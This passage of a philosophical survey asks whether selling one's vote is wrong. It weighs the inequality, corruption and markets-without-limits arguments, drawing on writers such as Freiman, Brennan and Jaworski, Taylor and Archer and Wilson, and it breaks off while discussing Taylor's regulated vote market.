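# Is it wrong to sell one's vote? The inequality, corruption and commodification arguments

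## What selling a vote means and what is in dispute

Vote buying is giving someone money or goods in return for how, or whether, they vote. Almost every democracy forbids it. In the United States, every state bans it, and federal law bans it in federal elections. These bans are uncontroversial, but the election-law scholar Richard Hasen (2000) found in *Vote Buying* that the reasons for them are more open to challenge than they first appear. A vote market would let people buy and sell votes legally and openly. Most philosophers who have studied the idea reject it, but for different reasons, which do not all condemn the same transactions. A few writers think the ban is a mistake.

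### A sale and its near relatives

In *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism*, the political theorist Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2022) gives a simple example of selling a vote. He imagines that Britain had a vote market in 2016, when it held a referendum on whether the United Kingdom should leave the European Union. Sarah, who lives in London, would prefer the country to stay. Someone offers her £100 to vote Leave, and she decides she would rather vote Leave and have the money than vote Remain without it. Lippert-Rasmussen uses the example to separate how a voter ranks the possible results of an election from how she ranks the actions open to her on polling day. Sarah still prefers that the country stay, and the £100 changes only how she most wants to vote.

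The buyer here pays a particular person for how she marks her ballot, whichever side wins. Sarah's opinion matters less to the definition. If she had favoured leaving all along, she would still have sold her vote, though the buyer would have wasted his money.

Sarah keeps her ballot and fills it in as the buyer directs. John Holbo (2012), discussing his essay *Selling Votes* with readers online, described another form of sale, in which the seller does not vote at all. The two parties sign a contract, officials register it, and the buyer votes twice, in secret and however he likes. In either form, the seller gives up one vote in one election. Holbo writes that "It'll grow back" and likens the sale to working for pay, whereas giving up the vote for life would be closer to selling oneself into slavery.

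A payment for turning out leaves the choice on the ballot to the voter. A party can still gain votes by paying likely supporters to turn out, which political scientists call turnout buying. Some schemes are harder to classify. In *What Money Can't Buy* (1998), the political philosopher Michael Sandel describes a ballot measure that casino promoters proposed in Washington State in the mid-1990s to win approval for casino gambling. If it passed, a tenth of casino profits would go to the people who had voted in the election. They did not have to vote Yes to qualify, but they all had a financial reason to want Yes to win.

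People can also be paid to register to vote, before any vote is cast. In June 2026 a woman who had long collected signatures for ballot initiatives pleaded guilty to paying homeless people in Los Angeles $2 or $3 each to register. MyNewsLA reported the case under the headline *LACo Woman Pleads Guilty to Paying People in Skid Row to Vote* (2026), although the payments it describes were for registration.

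Paying someone to stay at home is the reverse of turnout buying, and it makes sense when the payer expects that person to support the other side. As one reader pointed out in reply to Holbo, British law counts both as bribery under section 113 of the Representation of the People Act 1983. In a two-way contest, bringing out a supporter who would have stayed at home or keeping an opponent at home moves the margin by one vote, while paying an opponent to switch sides, as Sarah's buyer did, moves it by two.

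A candidate who promises a tax cut is offering voters money too. But the benefit comes through public policy, depends on the candidate winning, and reaches everyone the policy covers, including those who voted against it. Sandel doubts that these differences matter as much morally as people think.

In a vote swap, two voters in different constituencies trade votes without money changing hands. Each favours a party that cannot win locally, so each agrees to vote for the other's party where it has a chance. Legislators do something similar, called logrolling, when they support each other's bills. Defenders of vote markets often cite logrolling as a trade in votes that everybody already tolerates. *The Ethics of Voting*, an article in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia, replies that trades among voters and trades among legislators differ in important ways. One such difference is probably that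 legislators usually vote in public, so each can check whether the other kept the deal, and constituents can judge them both.

Hasen offers a useful rule for these borderline cases, which is to ask why buying votes in political elections is objectionable and then whether that reason applies to the practice in question. He examines five practices that resemble vote buying: paying people to turn out, logrolling among legislators, ordinary campaign promises and donations, the sale of shareholders' votes in companies, and elections to special districts. He argues that this resemblance alone does not settle whether they are objectionable. By the same reasoning, someone who opposes vote sales because such sales favour the rich may not object to a vote swap, while someone who thinks a vote should never be traded for private advantage may object to some swaps.

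### The seller, the buyer and the law

Three questions about Sarah's £100 are easy to confuse: whether she was wrong to take it, whether the buyer was wrong to offer it, and whether the law should forbid such deals.

Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that poor people who sell their votes to buy food may be doing nothing wrong, because morality perhaps allows them to give their own pressing needs extra weight. He thinks it could still be wrong to legalise vote markets. This defence, if it works, applies only to the seller, so a buyer who wants to win an election needs a different one.

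A law that permits vote selling permits every sale. One sale will almost never change a result, but ten thousand might, so a person can think Sarah's conduct trivial and still want a ban. A person can also consistently condemn her and oppose the ban. Sandel warns that even where a sale is morally objectionable, a ban may do more harm than good, and there may be better ways to discourage the practice. Lippert-Rasmussen goes further and denies that an act's being wrong is enough to give the state any reason to forbid it. He thinks the state does have a reason if a ban would make the wrong less common. The case for a ban then depends partly on the factual question of whether bans reduce vote selling.

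Much apparent disagreement in this literature comes from writers answering different questions. Sandel asks in his lectures which sales are objectionable and says outright that he is not asking which to prohibit. Lippert-Rasmussen asks about legalisation and discusses individual sales only where they shed light on it. Holbo asks, as many defenders of vote markets do, why the law should let citizens abstain but stop them from abstaining for an even better reason, such as cash. Even if nobody could answer this challenge to the law, it would not show that the seller had behaved well, since people may have a legal right to use their votes badly.

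Philosophers often call something "pro tanto wrong", meaning that it is wrong unless something weightier outweighs it. According to Lippert-Rasmussen, a large majority of the philosophers who have examined vote markets think it pro tanto wrong to legalise them. He agrees, but adds that legalisation would be defensible if a fanatical believer in free markets credibly threatened to set off a doomsday bomb unless the law changed. Vote markets would still be harmful in that case, but the government would have a stronger reason to allow them. More realistic reasons might also outweigh the harm, so a defender of vote markets can grant that they are pro tanto wrong and still argue that their benefits are large enough to justify them.

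### Where the debate came from

Economists made a case for payments between voters well before philosophers began to argue about them. In the chapter *Simple Majority Voting* of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock observed that many people vote in referendums from a sense of duty and with little interest in the issue, yet even their faint preferences may decide the result. If citizens who felt strongly could compensate those who hardly cared, both groups might be much better off, and a ban on such deals prevents that gain.

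James Tobin, a Keynesian macroeconomist, conceded in "On Limiting the Domain of Inequality" (1970) that a competent economics student could prove that a voluntary trade in votes benefits both parties. But he argued that the legitimacy of the political process depends on forbidding the trade, because a vote market would concentrate political power among the rich.

Tobin did not oppose markets in general. *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (Dimand, 2003), a retrospective that borrows Tobin's title, describes his two-part programme. A negative income tax would pay cash to people on low incomes and leave market prices alone, while commodities essential to life and citizenship would be distributed equally outside the market. Tobin would let incomes differ but keep those differences from determining who got a few particular goods, and the vote was among the clearest candidates for this treatment.

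The political theorist Michael Walzer built a general theory around a similar thought in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argued that a society distributes many kinds of goods, such as money, office, medical care and schooling, and that each kind has its own proper principle of distribution. Inequality within one sphere need not be unjust, but it is unjust for people to convert an advantage in one sphere into advantages in others. The winner of an election can justly have more political power than the loser, but the office should not also bring the winner better medical care or better schools for their children.

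Money converts into other goods more easily than anything else does, so Walzer drew up a list of "blocked exchanges", trades that a society forbids because money should not decide who gets the good. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a blogger's summary of the chapter, lists many of them: human beings, political power and influence, criminal justice, the freedoms of speech, press, religion and assembly, marriage and procreation rights, the right to leave the community, and exemption from military service or jury duty. Walzer counted both the citizen's vote and the official's decision as political power, so selling a vote and taking a bribe break the same rule. On his theory, if money could buy votes, success in business would also determine a person's share of political power, and the boundary between the two spheres would be gone.

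For Walzer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises him, a society is just if and only if its practices accord with the shared values and cultural understandings of its people. If a society stopped thinking of votes as something money should not buy, Walzer's reason for banning their sale would seem to lapse there. Sandel calls the general danger conventionalism, meaning that a critic who relies on prevailing opinion to decide how a good should be valued has no grounds for objecting once that opinion changes. Tobin's argument avoids this difficulty because it depends on what rich buyers would do with the votes they bought. It would be much weaker in a society where nobody was much richer than anybody else.

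In 1998 Sandel told an audience at Oxford that "No one defends the outright purchase and sale of votes." This was more accurate about philosophers than about economists, given what Buchanan and Tullock had written in 1962. Christopher Freiman has since defended vote selling in print, as have Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, writing together, so the claim is no longer true of philosophers either.

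### A short guide to the arguments

Hasen sorts the reasons for a ban into three kinds. According to equality arguments, vote sales would give the rich more political power and the poor less. According to efficiency arguments, buyers would try to recover what they spent from public funds, and society as a whole would lose. Buchanan and Tullock appealed to efficiency on the other side of the debate, and which side it supports depends on whose gains and losses the economist counts. Inalienability arguments rest on the claim that a vote is not the kind of thing its holder may sell. The philosopher Debra Satz (2023) briefly makes such an argument in *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets*, where she writes that vote sellers exchange an asset they do not fully own as individuals. She applies this even to an ideal market in which all the parties are well informed, have equal market power and gain from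 the trade. Hasen cautions that all three kinds of argument depend on debatable assumptions about what voting is and how the political system works.

Lippert-Rasmussen draws finer distinctions and lists five standard objections. "Republican" here refers to the old tradition of civic self-government, not the US Republican Party.

| Objection | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Plutocracy | The rich can better afford to buy votes and the poor have more reason to sell them, so opportunities for political influence shift towards the rich. |
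| Autonomy | Voters who sell ignore the full range of a party's policies, and their choice is less their own. |
| Meaning | Votes have a cultural meaning that trade violates, after which people can no longer express commitment to their political community by voting. |
| Republican | Voters have a duty to support the candidate they believe will promote the common good, and vote markets would lead more of them to vote for other reasons. |
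| Indifference | Vote markets wear away voters' interest in public affairs. |

He calls these objections powerful but bases his own case on a sixth, that citizens who trade votes fail to relate to one another as equals.

The two lists overlap only partly. The plutocracy objection is the same as Hasen's equality argument, and the meaning and republican objections are closest to his inalienability argument. His efficiency argument has no counterpart among the five objections. Neither list has a separate entry for the worry that a seller in desperate need of money cannot really refuse an offer. Sandel calls this the argument from coercion and contrasts it with the argument from corruption, which holds that buying and selling degrades certain goods. He points out that the argument from coercion gives no reason to object to sales in a society with fair background conditions, but he thinks the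 argument from corruption would still apply there.

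## The case for allowing vote sales

Most defenders of vote markets defend a limited version. Lippert-Rasmussen notes that some want careful regulation and would allow sales only in special circumstances. The libertarian economist Walter Block, however, has endorsed a market without restrictions. Critics usually respond to Christopher Freiman, who in 2014 presented himself as the first philosopher to argue that vote selling should be legal. Jason Brennan had already argued that it could be morally permissible. In *Vote Markets*, Freiman offers four reasons for lifting the ban and accepts that strong enough objections could outweigh them.

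### Exchange and liberty

Freiman begins with the ordinary argument for markets. Two people trade a can of Mountain Dew for a dollar only if one would rather have the dollar and the other would rather have the drink. Likewise, a voter will sell her vote for $50 only if she values the money more, and a buyer will pay that much only if he values the vote more. Both expect to benefit, and the ban on vote sales deprives them of that gain.

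Freiman admits that vote sales can harm other people. If Sally sells her vote to Brent, who uses it to support an unjust policy, the policy harms citizens who never agreed to the sale. This is a voting externality, the effect of one person's vote on everyone else bound by the result. But Sally could have supported the same policy without being paid, out of self-interest or because she believed a mistaken theory, and the state would not have stopped her. Freiman infers that a state that gives her so much discretion over her vote should also let her sell it. *Impartiality and democracy*, which objects to such trades, quotes his name for this idea, a "presumption of voter liberty".

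Lachlan Umbers (2017), in *The Institutions of Democracy*, replies that the argument would establish at most a right to sell votes, not a right to buy them. The law gives each citizen discretion over one vote, and Brent wants to direct at least two. A government could punish only buyers and leave Sally as free as before to vote badly. However, a right to sell would be of little use to her if nobody could lawfully buy.

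Defenders of markets in contested goods often appeal to autonomy. They argue that taking an option away leaves people less able to run their own lives, so whoever wants to take it away must justify doing so. In *Autonomy, Vote Buying, and Constraining Options*, the philosopher James Stacey Taylor rejects Freiman's version of this argument. Whether or not he is right, the argument is hard to apply to votes, because the option to sell would let employers and creditors pressure voters into selling.

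Freiman's remaining reasons are that prices would let intense preferences count, and that democracies already permit practices much like vote buying.

### Letting strong preferences count

Elections normally count votes without measuring how strongly voters care about the result. Freiman imagines an electorate in which 50.01% barely prefer candidate A and 49.99% strongly prefer candidate B. Under majority rule, A wins. Freiman thinks a victory for B would better reflect citizens' preferences and be more democratic. In a vote market, B's supporters could buy the few votes they need from people who barely prefer A.

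Umbers describes an electorate of 10,001 in which 5,501 people prefer candidate C and 4,500 prefer D. Suppose a win for C is worth $10 to each of C's supporters and a win for D is worth $1,000 to each of D's. If C wins, C's supporters gain $55,010 in total and D's supporters miss out on $4.5 million. If D's supporters each paid about $61, they could give every C supporter $50 to accept defeat, and all 10,001 people would be better off than if C had won.

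A market would not compensate everyone, however. D's side needs only 501 votes, so it would pay 501 people, and the other 5,000 C supporters would lose the result they wanted and receive nothing. The total gain would still be very large on these figures, but the trade would benefit the buyers and sellers while leaving the other C supporters somewhat worse off. The intensity argument therefore requires weighing gains against losses, which the simple argument from exchange does not.

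In *Voting with intensity* (2000), the law professor Saul Levmore gives an example in which no voter receives any money. Two weeks before a presidential election, candidate B trails candidate G by 52 points to 48. B's supporters announce that if B wins, they will give $1 billion to the environmental causes that G supports. A voter who backs G mainly for environmental reasons might now do better under B. The offer also shows how strongly B's supporters feel, and Levmore suggests that it could provoke a useful discussion of environmental values. He observes that elections are one of the few settings where people who badly want something can't bid more for it or give up something else to get it.

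Though Levmore calls the usual explanations for the ban "plausible, but somewhat flimsy", he does not recommend open vote markets for general elections. Society often puts decisions to a vote because it does not want wealth to settle them, and he wants to know whether intense preferences can count without shifting enormous power to the rich. In a large election, he expects collective action problems to defeat any attempt to learn from prices how strongly voters feel, and perhaps to produce perverse results. He is open to cautious experiments with some features of a market.

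Umbers doubts that prices would measure how strongly people care, even among a few voters. He imagines Sue, David and George voting on a cut in corporate tax, where extra votes cost $20 each. Each buys three, and Sue and David, who favour the cut, beat George by eight votes to four. In a second referendum, on same-sex marriage, each buys seven extra votes. Their spending suggests that each cares about twice as much about marriage as about tax, but it does not show how much George cares compared with Sue. If he cares more than twice as much about the tax cut as either of the others, the market has produced the wrong result by its own standard. People with little money may buy very few votes even when they care a great deal. Freiman would let the state cap spending on votes to restrain the rich, though a cap would also hide differences in how much the people who reached it cared.

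Umbers also expects a shortage of buyers. Every D supporter benefits from D's victory whether or not she helped to pay for it, so each has a reason to leave the buying to others. Using an economic model, Macé (2020) reports in *Vote trading markets* that a market in which people pay one another for votes is highly inefficient even if all citizens have the same budget. Freiman is right that majority rule can override a minority that cares far more than the majority does, but it is much less clear that selling votes would reliably correct this.

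### The markets-without-limits thesis

In *Markets without Limits*, Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski defend what they call the markets-without-limits thesis: "If you may do it for free, then you may do it for money." The chapter *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money* also gives a longer version, which says that if a person may have, use and dispose of something for free, and it does not belong to somebody else, then that person may buy and sell it, except in special circumstances. On this view, a market never makes a permissible act wrong. To refute the thesis, a critic must find a case where the buying or selling helps to explain the wrong.

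Brennan and Jaworski still accept that nobody should sell what nobody should have or do in the first place, and they give child pornography as an example. Hired killing is wrong because killing is wrong. A student who hands in a bought essay cheats, but she would be cheating just as much if a friend had given her the essay.

Brennan and Jaworski also accept what they call incidental limits. Kevin should not sell his vintage camera if he has promised Jane to keep it, and a shop should not sell a baseball bat to a man who says he will beat his girlfriend to death with it. Cameras and bats are still things people may sell. Brennan and Jaworski deny only that there are inherent limits, meaning goods that people may normally possess or give away but may never trade for money.

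Most people think votes are a good that should not be sold. Brennan and Jaworski answer with an example set on election day in 2016. Mary does not plan to vote, but her friend Natalie, a long-time activist, offers her $100 to vote a straight Democratic ticket, and Mary does so. If Mary may vote that way for free, they argue, she may also take money for it, and Natalie may pay her. The argument covers only votes that the seller may cast for free. Brennan argues in his own book on the ethics of voting that some ways of voting are wrong, and it does not justify selling one of those votes.

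The political theorist Benjamin Barber attacked the whole approach in a symposium in the online magazine Cato Unbound. He accused Brennan and Jaworski of ignoring power, public goods and the costs that private deals impose on outsiders. In one of his examples, someone who hates the singer Patti Smith buys every ticket to her concert to keep the hall empty. A limit on tickets per buyer protects fairness, a public good that the market cannot supply by itself.

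Brennan replied that none of this counted against the thesis, which concerns what people may sell and is compatible with strict rules on how they sell it. A social democrat could accept the thesis and insist on heavily regulated markets, while a libertarian could reject it and still oppose every regulation. Barber's limit on tickets is a rule about how to sell them. Similarly, Barber's worry about a single buyer might justify limiting how many votes one person could buy without showing that Mary was wrong to take the $100.

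In the symposium Brennan and Jaworski also say that to prove them wrong, a critic must find something that people may have, use or exchange for free but not for money, and show that no possible market design would remove the objection. This makes their thesis hard to refute but of limited use to a campaign to legalise vote sales. One acceptable arrangement, however unlikely, is enough to save the thesis, but a legislature has to consider the sales that legalisation would actually produce.

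### Asked by a friend or paid by one

Suppose Natalie had simply asked Mary to vote the Democratic ticket, and Mary had done it as a favour. Most people would see little wrong with that. Mary casts the same ballot as she would for $100, and it has the same effect on the country. Her motive is friendship, which has no more to do with the merits of the candidates than the money does. This is a strong argument, and anyone who condemns the sale needs to explain what difference the money makes.

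One possible answer is that Mary kept control of her vote. A person who votes at a friend's request can still ask for reasons and change her mind in the polling booth, while a seller has taken on an obligation. But Mary could have promised Natalie her vote without payment, and she would then have been obliged in much the same way.

The distinction matters more when the seller hands over the ballot itself. Umbers likens a sale such as Mary's to hiring a guitarist for a party, since the guitarist sells a performance and keeps the guitar. If the buyer takes over the ballot, the unpaid equivalent would be giving a friend a blank ballot to fill in however she liked, and it is far from obvious that this is permissible. Levmore compares the right to vote to a party invitation, which a guest may use but may not pass on, because who comes affects the other guests. If a ballot is like that, nobody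 may give it away, and the markets-without-limits thesis does not support selling it. Holbo's registered contracts would then need a separate defence.

Judges and referees are a harder case. A judge may find for the plaintiff and a referee may award a penalty, but neither may do so in return for money from the side that benefits. Brennan and Jaworski can reply that neither may do so as a favour to a friend either. On this view, the wrong is deciding for a reason other than the merits, and money is just a common example.

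But suppose the judge has already decided for the plaintiff on the merits, and only then accepts the plaintiff's money. The payment doesn't change the ruling, yet most people would still call the judge corrupt. This may be only because judges promise on taking office not to accept such payments, but the purpose of that promise is to assure people who must obey a ruling, and who cannot read the judge's mind, that it was not for sale. In this case the payment itself does seem to matter, even if it doesn't affect the decision.

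Unlike judges, voters swear no oath of impartiality, give no reasons and may openly vote for whoever will cut their taxes, which helps the case for allowing vote sales. Legally, a vote cast purely from self-interest is as valid as any other. The law doesn't settle whether voters morally owe their fellow citizens an honest judgment. Someone who thinks they do can accept the markets-without-limits thesis and still condemn Mary, because in their view she was already misusing her vote when she cast it as a favour. But anyone who finds the favour harmless will have trouble explaining what was wrong with the $100, at least if it was a single payment between friends.

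Ilya Somin, a law professor, would keep the ban on vote buying although he accepts the thesis. In *Markets with Just a Few Limits*, written for the same symposium, he grants that some payments might improve elections, for instance if the League of Women Voters paid citizens to make better-informed decisions. But he says that historically the overwhelming majority of vote buyers have wanted support for their narrow interests or an unthinking vote for the party. A law that permitted only the good payments would need an official definition of a good reason to vote, and Somin doesn't trust any real government to write one without bias.

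Somin makes the same argument about juries. Anyone who thinks Natalie may pay Mary to vote well should presumably think that a stranger may pay a juror to reach the right verdict, and courts could hardly tell the well-meant bribes from the rest. According to Somin, voters and jurors both have a moral duty to promote the interests of strangers, who usually cannot protect themselves by going elsewhere, as a dissatisfied customer can. People who voted against a government still have to live under it.

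Somin gives no figures for his claim about history, and he may distrust governments too much. But his argument requires only that most sales would be harmful and that officials could not reliably identify the exceptions, not that every sale is wrong. Brennan and Jaworski's example of Mary and Natalie does not answer this argument, since a ban can be reasonable even if it prohibits some harmless deals.

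### Logrolling, earmarks and vote swaps

Freiman first compares vote selling to the existing practice of logrolling, which he sees as barter. One legislator might support a farm bill, for example, in return for help with a dam. If bartering votes is acceptable and money is only a more convenient means of exchange, Freiman sees no moral reason to forbid selling them. An essay in American Affairs likewise describes vote trading as the everyday substitute for bribing an indifferent majority.

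Taylor replies that the two practices differ enough to justify banning vote buying while permitting logrolling. One difference he cites is that legislators who trade votes all start with the same number. A member who gains influence over the dam gives up influence over the farm bill, whereas a rich person who buys citizens' votes gives up money and keeps all his political influence. This is a good reply because it identifies a way cash changes the trade without claiming that money is dirty.

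Logrolling may also be a poor standard for what is acceptable. Macé notes that trading votes benefits the traders but affects decisions that bind everyone, and that its overall effect is often negative. If vote sales are like logrolling, the similarity could be a reason to worry about logrolling.

The comparison with earmarking is closer to ordinary elections. Candidates may try to win votes by promising earmarks, which direct public money to a particular project or group. If a candidate may attract voters with $1,000 worth of subsidies, Freiman asks, why not with $1,000 in cash? Taylor again finds relevant differences, and objects that Freiman omits Sandel's point that vote buying, unlike earmarking, is secret. When a candidate promises an earmark in public, everyone who will have to pay for it can criticize it. But if vote buying were legal, the law could require buyers to publish their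 payments, which would remove this difference.

Some philosophers who liken campaign promises to vote buying draw a less permissive conclusion. In *Vote Buying and Tax-Cut Promises*, Thom Brooks argues that campaign promises are a form of vote buying and that both offer voters wrongful incentives. He would still leave promises legal because he thinks the two differ in enforceability.

Freiman also has a reply for readers who object to earmarks. If governments stopped granting such favours, he argues, buying votes would not be profitable, so buyers would have nothing to gain from the harmful outcomes that people fear. This may be true of buyers who want a return on their money, but it does not cover people who would pay to win on abortion or foreign policy. Freiman's argument from intensity depends on buyers like these, who care strongly about the result for its own sake.

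Vote swaps are a better test of what money adds, because they involve ordinary voters but no money. During the 2000 American presidential election, the website voteswap2000.com connected supporters of the Green candidate Ralph Nader in closely fought states with supporters of the Democrat Al Gore in states where the result was not in doubt. The Nader supporter would vote for Gore, and the Gore supporter would vote for Nader, who needed 5% of the national vote to qualify his party for federal funding. The site matched 5,041 people. Four days after it opened, California's secretary of state threatened its owners with prosecution, and they shut down the matching system.

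A federal appeals court later held that the threat had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Porter v. Bowen* (2007), Judge Raymond Fisher distinguished swapping votes from buying them, reasoning that a swapper makes no private profit and can gain only a slightly better chance of the election result she wants. In *Porter v. Jones* (2008), the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case, over a dissent by Judge Kleinfeld.

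On Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, the philosopher Joseph Bowen uses two cases to compare swapping votes with selling them. In the first, Ann and Ben, who support different parties but both put the same third party last, agree to swap votes. In the second, Carl offers Dana five pints of beer to vote for his party in her constituency, where the race is close and her own party cannot win. Bowen gives two reasons for treating the cases differently. First, a swap does not let the wealthy accumulate votes or take advantage of someone who needs the money. Second, Ann and Ben are still trying to shape how the country is governed, which is arguably what voting is for.

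A reader of the blog objected that swappers are not equal, because a vote in a marginal seat is worth more than one in a safe seat. Voters could therefore trade at two for one, or even 1.37 for one, which would give some people more votes because of where they live. Even so, none of them could use wealth from outside the swaps to keep buying votes.

Vote swapping supports the defenders of vote sales on one point. Ann votes for a party she does not prefer because of what someone else will do in return, and many people think this is permissible. There is therefore no general rule against making one's vote part of a bargain. American law already allows much political bargaining of this kind. A gun-rights group may offer a candidate its members' votes if he supports their cause, but offering him $10,000 for himself is a bribe. A critic of vote sales can consistently accept the first offer and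 reject the second if she can explain why private gain makes the difference.

### Who has to prove what

Freiman does not think his case is conclusive. He says good evidence that vote markets would lead to sufficiently bad election results might justify a ban, but he finds too little evidence that they would make results worse at all. Without that evidence, the argument depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Freiman, Brennan and Jaworski all place it mainly on those who want to forbid sales, as is usual for restrictions on what adults may trade.

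Taylor agrees with them about most goods but makes an exception for votes. He argues that a government can create a market in most things just by no longer forbidding it. But a vote buyer needs to check that the seller voted as agreed, and he can do so only if public institutions let him. Defenders of vote sales are therefore asking the state to help run the market as well as tolerate it, so they must offer positive reasons for it to do so. Taylor thinks none of Freiman's four reasons is sound.

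This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a working market. Holbo's version of a sale would face it too, because officials would have to register each contract and give the buyer a second ballot. Opponents of such a scheme are refusing to create a new institution, which requires less justification than taking away a freedom people already have.

The argument does less to justify punishing people like Mary and Natalie. A government could repeal the criminal penalties, keep the ballot secret and leave buyers to bear the risk that sellers won't vote as agreed. The users of voteswap2000.com also couldn't check how their partners voted, and the site told them that they were relying on a stranger's word. Some buyers have managed without official help too. In a 1996 election in Dodge County, Georgia, which Umbers describes, both campaigns set up tables at opposite ends of a courthouse during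 early voting and openly bid against each other, paying between $20 and $40 a vote. A defender who asked only for an end to prosecutions in such cases would not be asking the state to verify anything, and those who want to keep the penalties would still have to justify them.

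## The inequality argument: rich buyers and political power

The inequality argument for keeping the ban on vote selling is that without it, the rich could buy political power from the poor. Freiman rejects this argument but calls it probably the most common challenge to vote markets.

### From unequal wealth to unequal power

Suppose anyone may sell a vote for $50. For someone whose wealth is $10,000, that might buy a week's groceries, while someone with $100 million would hardly notice it. If the two care equally about the election, the poorer one is much more likely to sell. The richer one can also buy votes much more easily. Ten thousand votes would cost $500,000, which is half of one percent of the larger fortune and fifty times everything the poorer person owns. Votes would therefore tend to pass from the poor to the rich, and the law would come to reflect what the rich want.

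Satz (2010), in *Noxious Markets*, connects the danger Tobin warned of to an ideal of democracy in which citizens govern themselves together as equals. She counts the vote market as noxious, her term for a market that involves weak agency, vulnerability or serious harm, because it would damage citizens' equal standing.

Archer and Wilson (2014) argue in *Against Vote Markets* that governments should not legalise vote sales. Their reasons are that legalisation would probably increase political inequality based on wealth, and that anything that increases such inequality makes a political system less legitimate. A less legitimate system is, roughly, one with a weaker claim to make decisions for everyone.

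The argument's prediction is only about tendencies. Some poor people would refuse any offer, and rich buyers would not all want the same thing. Two millionaires on opposite sides of the abortion debate might spend heavily and cancel each other out. But on a question that divides the rich from the poor, such as a tax on large fortunes, most of the money would be on one side.

Levmore finds the argument a little hollow. He observes that people think the poor benefit from being able to trade most other goods, and that a saleable vote would be a new asset worth most to those with the least. This is true of the people who sell, but selling a vote, unlike selling a bicycle, can harm other poor people. If a poor woman sells her vote to someone who wants lower benefits, her poor neighbours are more likely to lose their benefits, and they get none of the money. The inequality argument can therefore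 justify a ban without assuming that sellers misjudge their own interests.

Writers who make the argument have different kinds of equality in mind. On Lippert-Rasmussen's version, rich and poor should have an equal opportunity to influence politics. They need not have equal influence, since a gifted speaker may win over more people than a dull one. Even if a poor voter who sells has had her opportunity and chosen to exchange it, keeping it would have been far harder for her than for a rich voter. She would have had to give up a week's groceries, while he can keep his vote at almost no sacrifice.

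Tobin and the political philosopher Thomas Christiano worried more about coercion. Governments enforce laws with fines and prisons, so whoever controls enough votes can decide what others will be forced to do. A generous billionaire could buy a majority and use it to raise benefits for the poor. The poor might be better off, but they would depend on his goodwill and could not vote him out if he changed his mind. Someone who fears such domination would mind much less if each rich person had one or two extra votes, too few to control anything, but someone who wants equal opportunity would still object.

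Taylor thinks the argument has to be that a vote market would give the poor too little influence or the rich too much. He thinks it is not enough to object that some candidates would win who would otherwise lose, or who lack majority support, and he notes that election results often depend on which voting procedure a country happens to use.

### Does money already decide elections?

Freiman replies that wealth buys political power even where vote sales are illegal. Rich people pay for advertising, donate to candidates and own newspapers and television stations. If unequal influence justified banning vote sales, he argues, it would also justify banning these activities.

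Many opponents of vote markets willingly accept part of this conclusion. Satz wants to regulate how people produce and distribute political information. Sandel suggests that the reason for rejecting a vote market may also be a reason to limit donations to candidates.

Freiman thinks this concession helps his case. If regulation can stop the rich from dominating through donations, it should also be able to stop them from dominating by buying votes. Besides a cap on spending, he suggests in *Vote Markets* a limit on how many votes each person may buy. He argues that anyone who doubts such limits would work is doubting electoral regulation in general. He also suggests that vote purchases might be easier to supervise than campaign finance, which is more complex.

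Archer and Wilson object that the ban on vote sales may be one of the regulations that now limit the power of wealth. They imagine a man who wants to abolish gun controls and says this would be safe because the country already has measures that keep violent crime down. Gun controls are among those measures, so he can't assume that the rest would work as well without them. Likewise, Freiman can't assume that the other limits on wealth would work as well if votes could be sold. He needs some evidence that a regulated vote market would succeed, although the analogy doesn't show that it would fail.

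They also argue that the usual remedy for unequal campaign money would not work for votes. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, proposed that the state fund political parties from taxes so that they would not depend on rich donors. The equivalent for a vote market would be to give every citizen the same sum to spend on other people's votes. This would give everyone equal means to buy votes, but poor people would still be under more pressure to sell theirs.

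Suppose a town has 50 rich and 50 poor voters, and the government gives each of them a $50 voucher that can only be used to buy votes. At a price of $100, all the poor sell and none of the rich do. The vouchers are worth $5,000 in total, enough to buy the 50 votes on sale. If each group pools its vouchers, each group can buy 25 votes. The rich then control 75 votes and the poor 25, even though everyone received the same voucher.

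Finally, Archer and Wilson argue that one system can be less legitimate than another even if both have the same inequality of influence. A rich newspaper owner has more say than other citizens, but a government that stopped private citizens from publishing political opinions would destroy freedom of speech. A society can reasonably accept some inequality to protect that freedom. Archer and Wilson see no fundamental value that requires vote sales, so the same inequality would be harder to excuse in a vote market.

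Freiman would presumably cite the voter's liberty to use her vote as she likes. Even if that is a value, it seems less important than free speech, because people who cannot sell their votes can still say, publish and vote for whatever they want. Advertisers also have to change voters' minds, whereas vote buyers only have to offer a good enough price. A poor person who has seen a hundred advertisements can still vote against the advertiser.

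Freiman is right that opponents of vote markets should be troubled by much of what is already legal. But if the rich already have too much power, that is a poor reason to give them another way to get it. The strength of his reply depends on the regulations he proposes, which he describes only in outline. Taylor has worked out a much more detailed scheme.

### Taylor's regulated market

Taylor rejects Freiman's case for vote markets, but he thinks the inequality argument works only against unrestricted markets. To show this, he designs a market meant to keep the rich from dominating the poor.

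Taylor imagines a society of 100 voters in three classes and first sets prices so that everyone is equally tempted to sell. A single price of $50 would tempt the poor far more than the rich, so each seller instead receives 0.01% of the median wealth of her class.

Buyers would otherwise buy the cheap votes of the poor, so Taylor requires them to buy votes in packages with the same mix of classes as the society. Votes bought beyond those proportions would not count.

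| Class | Voters | Median wealth | Price of one vote | Votes in a package | Cost in a package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 30 | $10,000 | $1 | 3 | $3 |
| Middle | 60 | $500,000 | $50 | 6 | $300 |
| Rich | 10 | $100,000,000 | $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 |

The rich can still afford more packages than anyone else. The poor might try to resist by agreeing not to sell, but each would be tempted to break the agreement. Taylor therefore requires at least two rival buyers with equal budgets. A poor voter would get her dollar from either side, so she could sell to the party whose policies she liked better. Parties would then have to offer poor voters policies as well as money. Taylor accepts that the rich would probably do most of the buying, but he thinks this competition would keep them from ignoring everyone else.

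Archer later worked through Taylor's figures with two other philosophers, Bart Engelen and Viktor Ivanković. One package costs $10,303, more than a typical poor person owns. If everyone were willing to sell, one rich person could buy all ten packages, and so every vote in the society, for $103,030, about 0.1% of a rich person's wealth. Eleven poor people would have to pool almost everything they had to do the same.

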